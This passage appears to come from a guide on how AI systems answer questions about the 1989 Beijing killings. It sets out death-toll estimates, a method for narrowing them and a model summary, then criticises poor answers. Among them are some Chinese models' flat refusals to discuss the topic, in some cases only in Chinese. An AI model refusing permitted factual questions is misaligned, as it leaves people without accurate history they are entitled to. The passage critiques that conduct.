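A plausible range for the number killed is about 400 to 3,000. The lower bound comes from hospital evidence, and the upper bound from the American embassy's judgement that civilian deaths probably did not reach 3,000. The upper bound is less reliable because several of the higher estimates rely on the Red Cross figure.

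Outsiders can't narrow the range much while hospital, police and cremation records stay closed. Even one complete hospital list with names would help. If it named 100 dead civilians and 40 of them were also among the roughly 200 on the families' list, that would suggest the families had found about 40 per cent of the victims, for a total near 500. If only ten matched, the total would be nearer 2,000. The method works only if the families were as likely to find people on the hospital list as anyone else who died.

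An AI could put all this into about 100 words:

Chinese troops killed hundreds of civilians, and possibly thousands, as they took control of Beijing on 3 and 4 June 1989. Most died on streets leading to Tiananmen Square, and fewer in the square itself. Victims' relatives have identified 202 people by name. Credible estimates range from about 400 to 3,000, with weaker evidence for the higher ones. A British diplomatic cable gave an unconfirmed, second-hand figure of 10,000. The government admitted 241 deaths, including soldiers, but still withholds its records, so nobody can give an exact number. Hospital or cremation registers could narrow the range.

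### Three poor answers

Some Chinese models respond, "I can't discuss this topic." This refusal breaks the second standard, because an AI can say firmly that the killings happened even though it can't give an exact number. If the model refuses only in Chinese, it also breaks the seventh standard, which requires the same substance in every language.

It is false balance to write, "The government says about 200 people died while it was restoring order, and critics say thousands. The truth is probably somewhere in between." This breaks the fourth standard because it treats the government's admitted minimum as a rival estimate of the total. "Somewhere in between" also encourages the averaging that the sixth standard forbids.

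The sentence "The army killed 10,000 people in Tiananmen Square" gives a single figure without any uncertainty. It breaks the third standard because most of the hundreds of web pages that repeat the number trace back to one cable. It also puts the deaths in the wrong place, so anyone who wants to deny the massacre can refute the sentence without addressing the killings at Muxidi.
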